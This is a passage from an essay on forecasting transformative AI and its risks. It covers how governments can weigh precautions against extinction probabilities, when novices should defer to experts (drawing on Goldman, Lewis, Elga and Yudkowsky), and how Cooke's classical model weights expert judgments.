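In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who discloses that she works for Metaculus, replies on behalf of forecasters. She argues that stating beliefs as probabilities lets others check who is usually right about AI progress, and that numbers can complement tools such as scenario planning. This is a good defence of forecasting milestones, a practice Narayanan and Kapoor already accept. It is a weaker defence of forecasting extinction, because nobody would be alive to check a forecast that came true.

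A stronger reply is that governments can't avoid relying on a probability, whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would remove a share *r* of the risk of a loss *V*. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, it is worth taking if the probability *p* of that loss satisfies

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *V*)

If extinction counts as a loss of only $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, then a $10 billion precaution that would remove a tenth of the risk is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the precaution as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if it refuses to give a number.

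Disagreement among experts matters to this decision when their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The tournament's medians were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, and the precaution is worthwhile at either. If the precaution cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 1%, and the government would have to decide which group to believe.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The second condition excludes every precaution whose only benefit is to make extinction less likely, however likely extinction may be, just as assuming zero risk would. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. It is hard to be confident of that while holding that nobody can estimate the risk, as a reader commented under their essay.

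They have two good answers. The first, about legitimacy, is that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so only those who want restrictions have to justify their numbers. Someone could accept this principle and still think the risk is high. The second, which another reader raised, is that knowing the probability of catastrophe isn't enough to know what a policy would change. In the formula, *r* is as uncertain as *p*, and if a restriction backfires, *r* is negative. Climate scientists can compare a policy with a world that does nothing about emissions, but AI has no clear "do nothing" case because companies already try to make their systems controllable, which customers want.

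Narayanan and Kapoor show that no published probability of extinction is well enough supported to justify an expensive policy by itself, which leaves open whether the risk is small. Their critics show that ignoring the risk is also a bet, but that doesn't make any particular estimate more reliable.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that experts record their ignorance separately by giving two figures, belief and plausibility, instead of one. Suppose an expert thinks the evidence gives 0.5% support to catastrophe and 59.5% to no catastrophe, and leaves the other 40% unassigned because nothing they know bears on it. Belief in catastrophe is then 0.5%, and its plausibility is 40.5%, the total if all the unassigned support went to catastrophe. The $10 billion precaution is worthwhile even at 0.5%. Whether the $100 billion one is worthwhile depends on how cautious the government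 chooses to be about the unassigned 40%, which forecasters cannot decide for it.

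## When deferring to experts is warranted

Governments, companies and ordinary people have to act on AI before the experts agree, and few of them can check the forecasts themselves, so they have to decide whose to trust. Deference means adopting someone's judgment because of who holds it, without assessing the reasons for it. We routinely defer to doctors and pilots, but they have treated patients and flown aeroplanes before, whereas no forecaster has experienced transformative AI.

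### What a novice can check

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts* (2001) how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He compared the novice to a juror listening to two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use to judge experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

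Suppose one expert tells a novice that transformative AI will arrive by 2030, and another says not before 2060. The novice may be unable to judge crucial steps in either argument, such as whether current methods are enough, but can still notice if one expert rebuts every point the other makes and gets no reply. Goldman thinks this is some sign of greater knowledge, though a quick and polished speaker may just have had good coaching. The test is useful for timelines, where anyone can ask whether a researcher who still expects AGI around 2050 has an answer to METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has become twice as fast. It is less useful for outcomes. In the 2023 project on AI risk, each side could describe the other's case well, and eight weeks of argument produced no clear winner.

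Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts, because the people who award a degree must be satisfied that the student has mastered the field's methods. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the field that awards it. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can do research in that field, and the title of superforecaster shows accuracy on mostly geopolitical questions. No institution tests people's ability to predict when transformative AI will arrive or what its consequences will be.

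A novice can often discover experts' interests more easily. Goldman describes a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs. Bias across a whole field is harder to spot, because other experts the novice consults will share it. For example, researchers may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to attract funding. Critics could suspect this of AI developers, who need investors, and of AI risk researchers, who need donors.

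Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice has of expertise. He argues that novices can use them, even though they can't judge an expert's answers at the time, because some answers become easy to check later. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees astronomers get many such predictions right can conclude that they know things other people don't, without learning any astronomy.

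Anyone can check a forecast of a benchmark score when the result is published a few months later. A forecast of transformative AI will also become easy to check eventually, but there is only one such event, and the novice needs to know whom to trust before it happens. Goldman adds that experts with proven records can vouch for others, such as the students they train. Someone who has forecast benchmarks well could therefore help a novice find other good forecasters of benchmarks. Nobody has a proven record of forecasting the consequences of transformative AI, so nobody can vouch for anyone else on that subject.

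### How far an opinion should move you

An expert's opinion is evidence, and its strength depends on how much more likely the expert would be to give it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that AGI will arrive by some date. The reader then asks an expert who would say "yes" with probability 0.6 if it will arrive by then, and 0.4 if it won't. Bayes' rule gives

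new odds = old odds × P(yes | true) / P(yes | false)

A reader who gives a claim a 30% probability has odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If an expert who is right 60% of the time endorses the claim, the reader should multiply those odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. This gives 0.64, which is a probability of about 39%. So an expert only slightly better than a coin toss should raise the reader's estimate by about nine percentage points.

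The table shows what happens when the reader asks ten experts of this kind.

| What the ten experts say | Odds multiplied by | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| All say yes, independently | 58 | 96% |
| All say yes, but five repeat one source and five repeat another | 2.25 | 49% |
| All say yes, but all repeat one source | 1.5 | 39% |
| Six say yes, repeating one source; four say no, independently | 0.30 | 11% |

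In the last row most of the experts say yes, but the reader should become much less confident that AGI will arrive by that date. This is why Goldman rejects simply counting heads. He writes the combined force of two experts, X and Y, who both accept a claim H, as

[P(X accepts H | H) / P(X accepts H | not H)] × [P(Y accepts H | X does, and H) / P(Y accepts H | X does, and not H)]

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. This is true even if Y copies X only 80% of the time, at random. Y's agreement counts only if Y had some chance of catching X's mistake, for instance by running a separate experiment or looking for flaws in X's reasoning.

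In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady objects that this principle does not always hold and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. If nine engineers who have used an unreleased model all choose to repeat one forecaster rather than another, their choice is some evidence of which forecaster is better. But Goldman's formula already counts that evidence, because such people are more likely to follow a forecaster who is right than one who is wrong, which puts the second bracket above 1. In practice, the reader has to find out how people came to agree.

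Opinions about AI are far from independent, because researchers see the same benchmark results and use the same products. Much of the change in opinion in autumn 2026 followed a single METR report. The 2,778 responses to the AI Impacts survey therefore provide much less evidence than 2,778 independent opinions would.

When experts adjust their forecasts towards each other's, averaging the forecasts gives some views extra weight. Suppose three researchers independently put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 80%, 40% and 40%, which averages 53%. If the second moves halfway towards the first before answering and reports 60%, the average rises to 60%, because the first researcher's view now counts one and a half times. Survey answers would be easier to combine if people were asked for two numbers, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one that also takes account of what others think.

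The same arithmetic shows how to discount for incentives. An opinion is weak evidence if the person would probably have expressed it whether or not it was true. Suppose a company leader who needs investors has a 95% chance of predicting AGI by 2030 if it is coming by then, and a 90% chance if it isn't. A reader who thought AGI by 2030 was 30% likely should move to only 31% after hearing the prediction. If the leader instead said that AGI would not arrive by 2030, the reader should drop to 18%, because people rarely say things that hurt their own fundraising. These probabilities are invented, and they are probably too harsh given how well company leaders' predictions have done lately.

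### The case for deferring

Gregory Lewis made a strong case for deference in a 2017 essay, which *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation* summarises. Lewis imagines two people who are equally good at identifying trees. One is 30% sure that a tree is an oak, and the other is 60% sure. A bystander who knows nothing else should say 45%. Lewis argues that the two people should also say 45%, since they have no more reason than the bystander to favour either estimate. On this view, people should average everyone's estimates, weighted by how good each person is at forming accurate beliefs, and give their own no special treatment. In practice this usually means following the experts' consensus, or being uncertain if there isn't one.

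Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives another reason for people to give an equal's conclusions the same weight as their own. Suppose two forecasters with equally good records disagree about a hundred questions. If one of them assumes each time that the other has probably made the mistake, that forecaster will end up believing they are the better of the two, although nobody has checked any of the answers, which Elga thinks is absurd.

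Elga distinguishes equals from "gurus", to whose judgment a person defers completely. Deferring to a guru means believing what the guru would believe if the guru also had your extra evidence, which may differ from the guru's latest statement. This matters for AI because expert opinion goes out of date so quickly. LEAP's experts gave their dates for AGI before METR's report on faster progress, so someone who defers completely to them should now believe what they would believe after reading it.

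Lewis expects many readers to know of an argument that seems to settle the matter, but he thinks the experts have probably heard it and still disagree. The best test, he says, is to show it to one of them. He also argues that readers who dismiss experts as biased should ask whether they themselves are any less biased. He concedes that lone dissenters are sometimes right, but thinks nobody can pick the right ones more often than not.

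Lewis's approach is hard to apply when it isn't clear who the experts are. His own example is the existence of God. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion, who have studied the arguments longest, are theists, perhaps because believers are more likely to choose the subject. AI risk raises a similar problem. People who study the danger full-time are far more worried than AI researchers in general, and they were probably more worried before they started. A reader who wants to defer has to judge for themselves how much of the specialists' worry comes from what they have learned.

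Anyone who defers to experts as strongly as Lewis recommends also seems obliged to give up his view, because few philosophers accept one so strong. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that a rule of always moving toward the views of people who disagree is incoherent for this kind of reason. He recommends doing so on many subjects, but not on how to handle disagreement. This exception looks convenient, though any rule about how to form beliefs needs some limit.

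Another worry is that if everyone deferred to experts, nobody would find new evidence or notice the experts' mistakes. Lewis's answer is to keep two estimates, one based on your own reasoning and one that also takes expert opinion into account. A researcher can then spend years developing an unpopular theory of AI progress while admitting that, all things considered, it is probably wrong.

### The case for judging the arguments

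Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, distrusts expert reassurance about timelines. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he argues that experts who call something "decades away" usually mean only that they can't see how to do it, and that they feel this way two years before a breakthrough as well as 50 years before. His examples include Wilbur Wright, who was pessimistic about flight in 1901, and the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction but oversaw the first one three years later.

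Yudkowsky also points out that the date of a breakthrough depends on the people who know most, and a typical expert knows less than they do. When Fermi's team was building its reactor in Chicago, most physicists had no way of knowing how close it was to working. If Yudkowsky is right, a survey of thousands of AI researchers could accurately report what the field thinks and still miss what the leading laboratory is about to do. This is a good reason to give extra weight to insiders, although they also have the most to gain from exaggerating.

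Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had just agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and scoring 80–90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. Within months, a new system raised the best score on that test from 50–60% to about 70%. The panelist's prediction had not failed, but it already looked less safe. Yudkowsky argues that people who can say what AI won't do in ten years should find it easy to say what it won't do in two.

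Experts may also be calm because other experts seem calm. Yudkowsky describes a 1968 experiment in which smoke began to fill a room where students were completing a questionnaire. When students were alone, 75% reacted, but only 10% did when two actors in the room pretended not to care. The calm faces around a student were not independent evidence that the room was safe.

These arguments justify less confidence in late dates, but not more confidence in early ones. Yudkowsky chose breakthroughs that surprised people and left out technologies such as commercial nuclear fusion. Experts have said for decades that fusion is decades away, and they haven't yet been wrong. He accepts that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right, and doubts that anyone can confidently predict the timing of such breakthroughs more than a year or two ahead. He and Lewis would therefore both recommend uncertainty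 about AI timelines, Lewis because the experts disagree and Yudkowsky because he thinks nobody has good enough grounds to be sure.

Writers disagree about when outsiders can trust their own judgment over the experts'. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky looks at the experts' incentives. He would never second-guess the price of Microsoft shares, because thousands of clever people compete to find errors in it, learn quickly whether they were right, and make money by correcting it. But he agreed with economics bloggers he had read who said Japan's central bank was creating too little money. The bank's governors earned no bonus when the economy grew, and nobody outside the bank could profit by fixing its policy, so a mistake could persist even if many people knew about it.

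One of the two main examples in Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* turned out to be weaker than it looked. Yudkowsky wrote that when the Bank of Japan changed course in 2013, Japan's economy grew by 2.3% after a period of falling output. Matthew Barnett checked the official figures in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* and found that output had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession, and that the trend did not clearly change afterwards. Barnett says the episode doesn't show an outsider beating the experts, but he doesn't say the bank was wrong to create more money.

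Aaronson's *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* repeated the story as a case in which the critics were right. He took it from the book, so counting his review as a second confirmation would be the mistake Goldman describes. His general point still holds, though. Disagreeing with an institution makes more sense when its incentives would stop even insiders who agreed with you from acting.

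By Yudkowsky's standard, expert timelines for AI are much less trustworthy than share prices. AI Impacts paid its respondents the same whatever they answered, and someone who correctly predicts AGI in 2045 will wait about two decades for the credit. People can bet on AI by buying shares in chip makers, but the price of those shares depends on profits rather than on when AI matches humans, and nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. So the experts' consensus, where there is one, could be badly wrong, but a particular reader wouldn't necessarily do better, because the reader gets no better feedback.

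*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for novices to settle a disputed question themselves, because experts' training gives them a significant advantage. That is surely right for questions about how AI works. But experts' training covers only part of the question of when transformative AI will arrive, so a careful reader is at less of a disadvantage there. A reader who has studied the arguments can reasonably give their own view more weight than they would in a dispute about eclipses, but not enough to be confident in any one decade.

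### Whether to defer to superforecasters

In 2026 some people concerned about AI safety argued that superforecasters' opinions about AI deserve little weight. They gave four good reasons to defer to people: they have a good record on the subject itself, their field reliably selects for true beliefs as mathematics does, they keep making arguments that turn out to be correct, or they are honest and much cleverer than you. The critics said that superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI. They said superforecasters had repeatedly underestimated benchmark results, and that the ones they had met were sensible but knew little about the technology. One critic, who had worked at a forecasting company, said that many superforecasters showed no interest in the arguments for expecting drastic change.

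Superforecasters can fairly be criticized for underestimating AI progress, but AI experts underestimated it too, though by somewhat less. In the spring of 2026, the superforecasters on LEAP's panel expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did. This evidence supports giving superforecasters' views on AI's abilities some weight, but less than the views of people with better records on the subject.

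The complaint that superforecasters ignore the arguments is less convincing. Many may do so, but the sceptics in the 2023 project, most of whom were superforecasters, studied the arguments closely and remained sceptical.

Defenders of superforecasters also replied that no one has a record covering everything that decides the outcome, including regulation, the spread of new technology and technical progress. They called the critics' reasoning circular because the critics judged superforecasters' arguments by their own beliefs about AI. The critics answered that everyone has to judge arguments by what they already believe. That is true, but it means the third reason for deferring will nearly always favour people who agree with you, so it should count for less than a record both sides can check.

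Whether to defer more to technical experts or to superforecasters depends on the question. A superforecaster will probably beat a chess master at predicting elections but lose badly at predicting the best chess move. Nobody has shown where long-range questions about AI fall between the two. The date transformative AI arrives may be closer to chess, because it depends on technical details, and the consequences closer to elections, because they depend on how governments and voters react. If so, technical experts deserve more weight on the date and superforecasters on the consequences, though neither group has earned much deference on the consequences.

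### Weighting experts by their scores

A decision-maker could test each expert and weight their answers by the results, instead of choosing between groups. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out the best-known way to do this, the "classical model", in his book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Scientists have used it to assess dangers such as volcanoes and melting ice sheets.

Experts first answer "seed" questions, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: one that the truth has a 5% chance of being below, one that it has a 50% chance of being below, and one that it has a 95% chance of being below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer in the lowest interval, nine in each of the middle two and one in the highest. Cooke's calibration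 score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance:

calibration = P(χ² > 2*N* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*))

Here *N* is the number of seed questions, *pᵢ* is the share of true answers that should fall in interval *i*, and *sᵢ* is the share that did. χ², in this case with three degrees of freedom, is a standard measure of how far counts differ from what we expect.

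An expert could be well calibrated by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke also rewards precision:

information = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *rᵢ*)

where *rᵢ* is the share of the whole range of plausible answers that falls in the interval. Narrow ranges score higher. The organisers average this over the questions and multiply it by the calibration score to get each expert's weight. Anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight at all.

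The table shows three imaginary experts who each answer 20 seed questions. For simplicity, it leaves out the cut-off.

| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 83% |
| Confident | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 17% |
| Very confident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 3.0 | Under 0.1% |

The very confident expert gives the most precise answers but has almost no influence, because half of the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores, which measure precision, differ by a factor of two or three. Precision therefore matters mostly when experts are about equally well calibrated.

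The evidence for the method is fairly good. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies that had used it. They set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, using a score that combined calibration and information. Weighted forecasts beat a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. Their advantage came from precision. They were about twice as informative as the simple average but somewhat less well calibrated. Cooke had an obvious interest in the result, and the test measured accuracy on other seed questions, not on the questions the studies were set up to answer.

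Experts' forecasts can be weighted by their accuracy on seed questions, whose answers can be checked, but these questions differ most from the question of interest when the event has never happened before. Experts on a volcano can be tested on its past eruptions. For AI, the available seed questions concern benchmark scores, company revenue or the cost of computing power over the next year or two, so the weights would favour people who are good at short-range forecasts of current AI. Using those weights for the chance of human extinction would assume that this skill carries over, and the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found no clear link between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk.

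The calibration formula in Cooke's method also treats the answers to seed questions as independent, but many answers about AI depend on how fast the best models improve. If that one trend decided all 20 answers, they would all fall in the same interval, and even a perfectly calibrated expert would score close to zero. An organiser would need seed questions on subjects that don't all move together, such as chip production, business adoption, wages and legislation. Separate weights for timelines and social effects would also be sensible. The method could then help identify which experts to trust about the next few years, but it would offer little guidance on whom to trust about later developments.

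### What to defer about

The amount of deference an expert deserves depends on the question more than on the person.

| Question | Whose view deserves extra weight | What to discount |
|---|---|---|
| How current AI works | Researchers in the relevant specialty | Knowledge that is more than a few months old |
| AI's abilities over the next year or two | People with good records on AI forecasts; company insiders | Insiders' habit of expecting things slightly too soon |
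| The date of transformative AI | Several groups, with none dominant | Self-selection, incentives and shared sources |
| Effects on jobs and growth | Economists, while AI still resembles earlier technology | Precedents that assume people keep most of the work |
| Extinction or permanent loss of control | No group by much | Differences in who joined each group |

Self-selection is harder to correct for than incentives, because people who join a field for its conclusions may be sincere. 80,000 Hours gives forecasts from two groups of superforecasters who used the same definition of AGI. Those in a 2022 tournament gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2047. In 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record and much more interest in AI, gave a 25% chance by about 2029. Selection can't explain the whole 18-year gap, because ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and Samotsvety's members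 knew more about the subject. But an outsider can't separate the effect of what they had learned from the effect of whatever drew them to AI.

A partial remedy for selection bias is to give more weight to how people change their forecasts than to their initial forecasts. Someone who joined an AI company because they expected AGI soon will give an early date whatever happens. But if that person moves the date later, or a long-standing sceptic moves it earlier, selection does not explain the change well.

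### Acting when experts differ by decades

Suppose that two equally credible experts remain after all these corrections. The first gives a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median date of 2029. The second gives 5%, with a median date of 2060. It is better to average their probabilities than their median dates. The averaged forecast gives a 32.5% chance by 2030 and leaves a large chance that transformative AI comes much later. Averaging the dates would suggest planning for the mid-2040s, when neither expert thinks it especially likely to arrive.

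A decision-maker who can't say exactly how much to trust each expert can work backwards from the decision. If *w* is the weight on the first expert, the chance of arrival by 2030 is

0.60*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*)

Suppose two experts seem equally credible, but the first puts the chance of transformative AI by a given date at 60% and the second puts it at 5%. A government can average their forecasts, giving more weight to the expert it trusts more. If a cheap precaution, such as training government staff to test AI systems, is worthwhile when the chance is above 10%, the government should take it unless the first expert deserves less than about 9% of the weight, which would be hard to justify. An expensive precaution that is worthwhile only above 40% requires giving the first expert at least 64% of the weight. The government can therefore take the cheap precaution without settling the disagreement,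 and should keep the expensive one ready while it looks for evidence about who is right.

Plans should also allow for experts who predict a later arrival being right. A 30-year-old who expects AGI by 2030 would be unwise to stop saving for retirement, because the savings will matter a lot if that date is wrong. A government that spent its entire research budget preparing for 2030 would have little left to prepare for a slower transition.

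Even a late date can be a reason to start now if preparation takes long enough. Yudkowsky, borrowing an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in 30 years, nobody would wait 29 years before thinking about it. A country that needs 15 years to build a competent regulator should start now if it expects transformative AI in 2041, and is already late if it expects it in 2030.

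Waiting for the experts to agree is itself a decision, and Yudkowsky thinks no event will be clear enough to make them agree in time. In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace replies that people became cautious about climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons without any single moment of alarm. Governments can do the same with AI by deciding in advance which results would justify which steps. For example, they could agree now to introduce stricter testing once AI completes month-long research projects unaided, even if the experts still disagree about the date of AGI.
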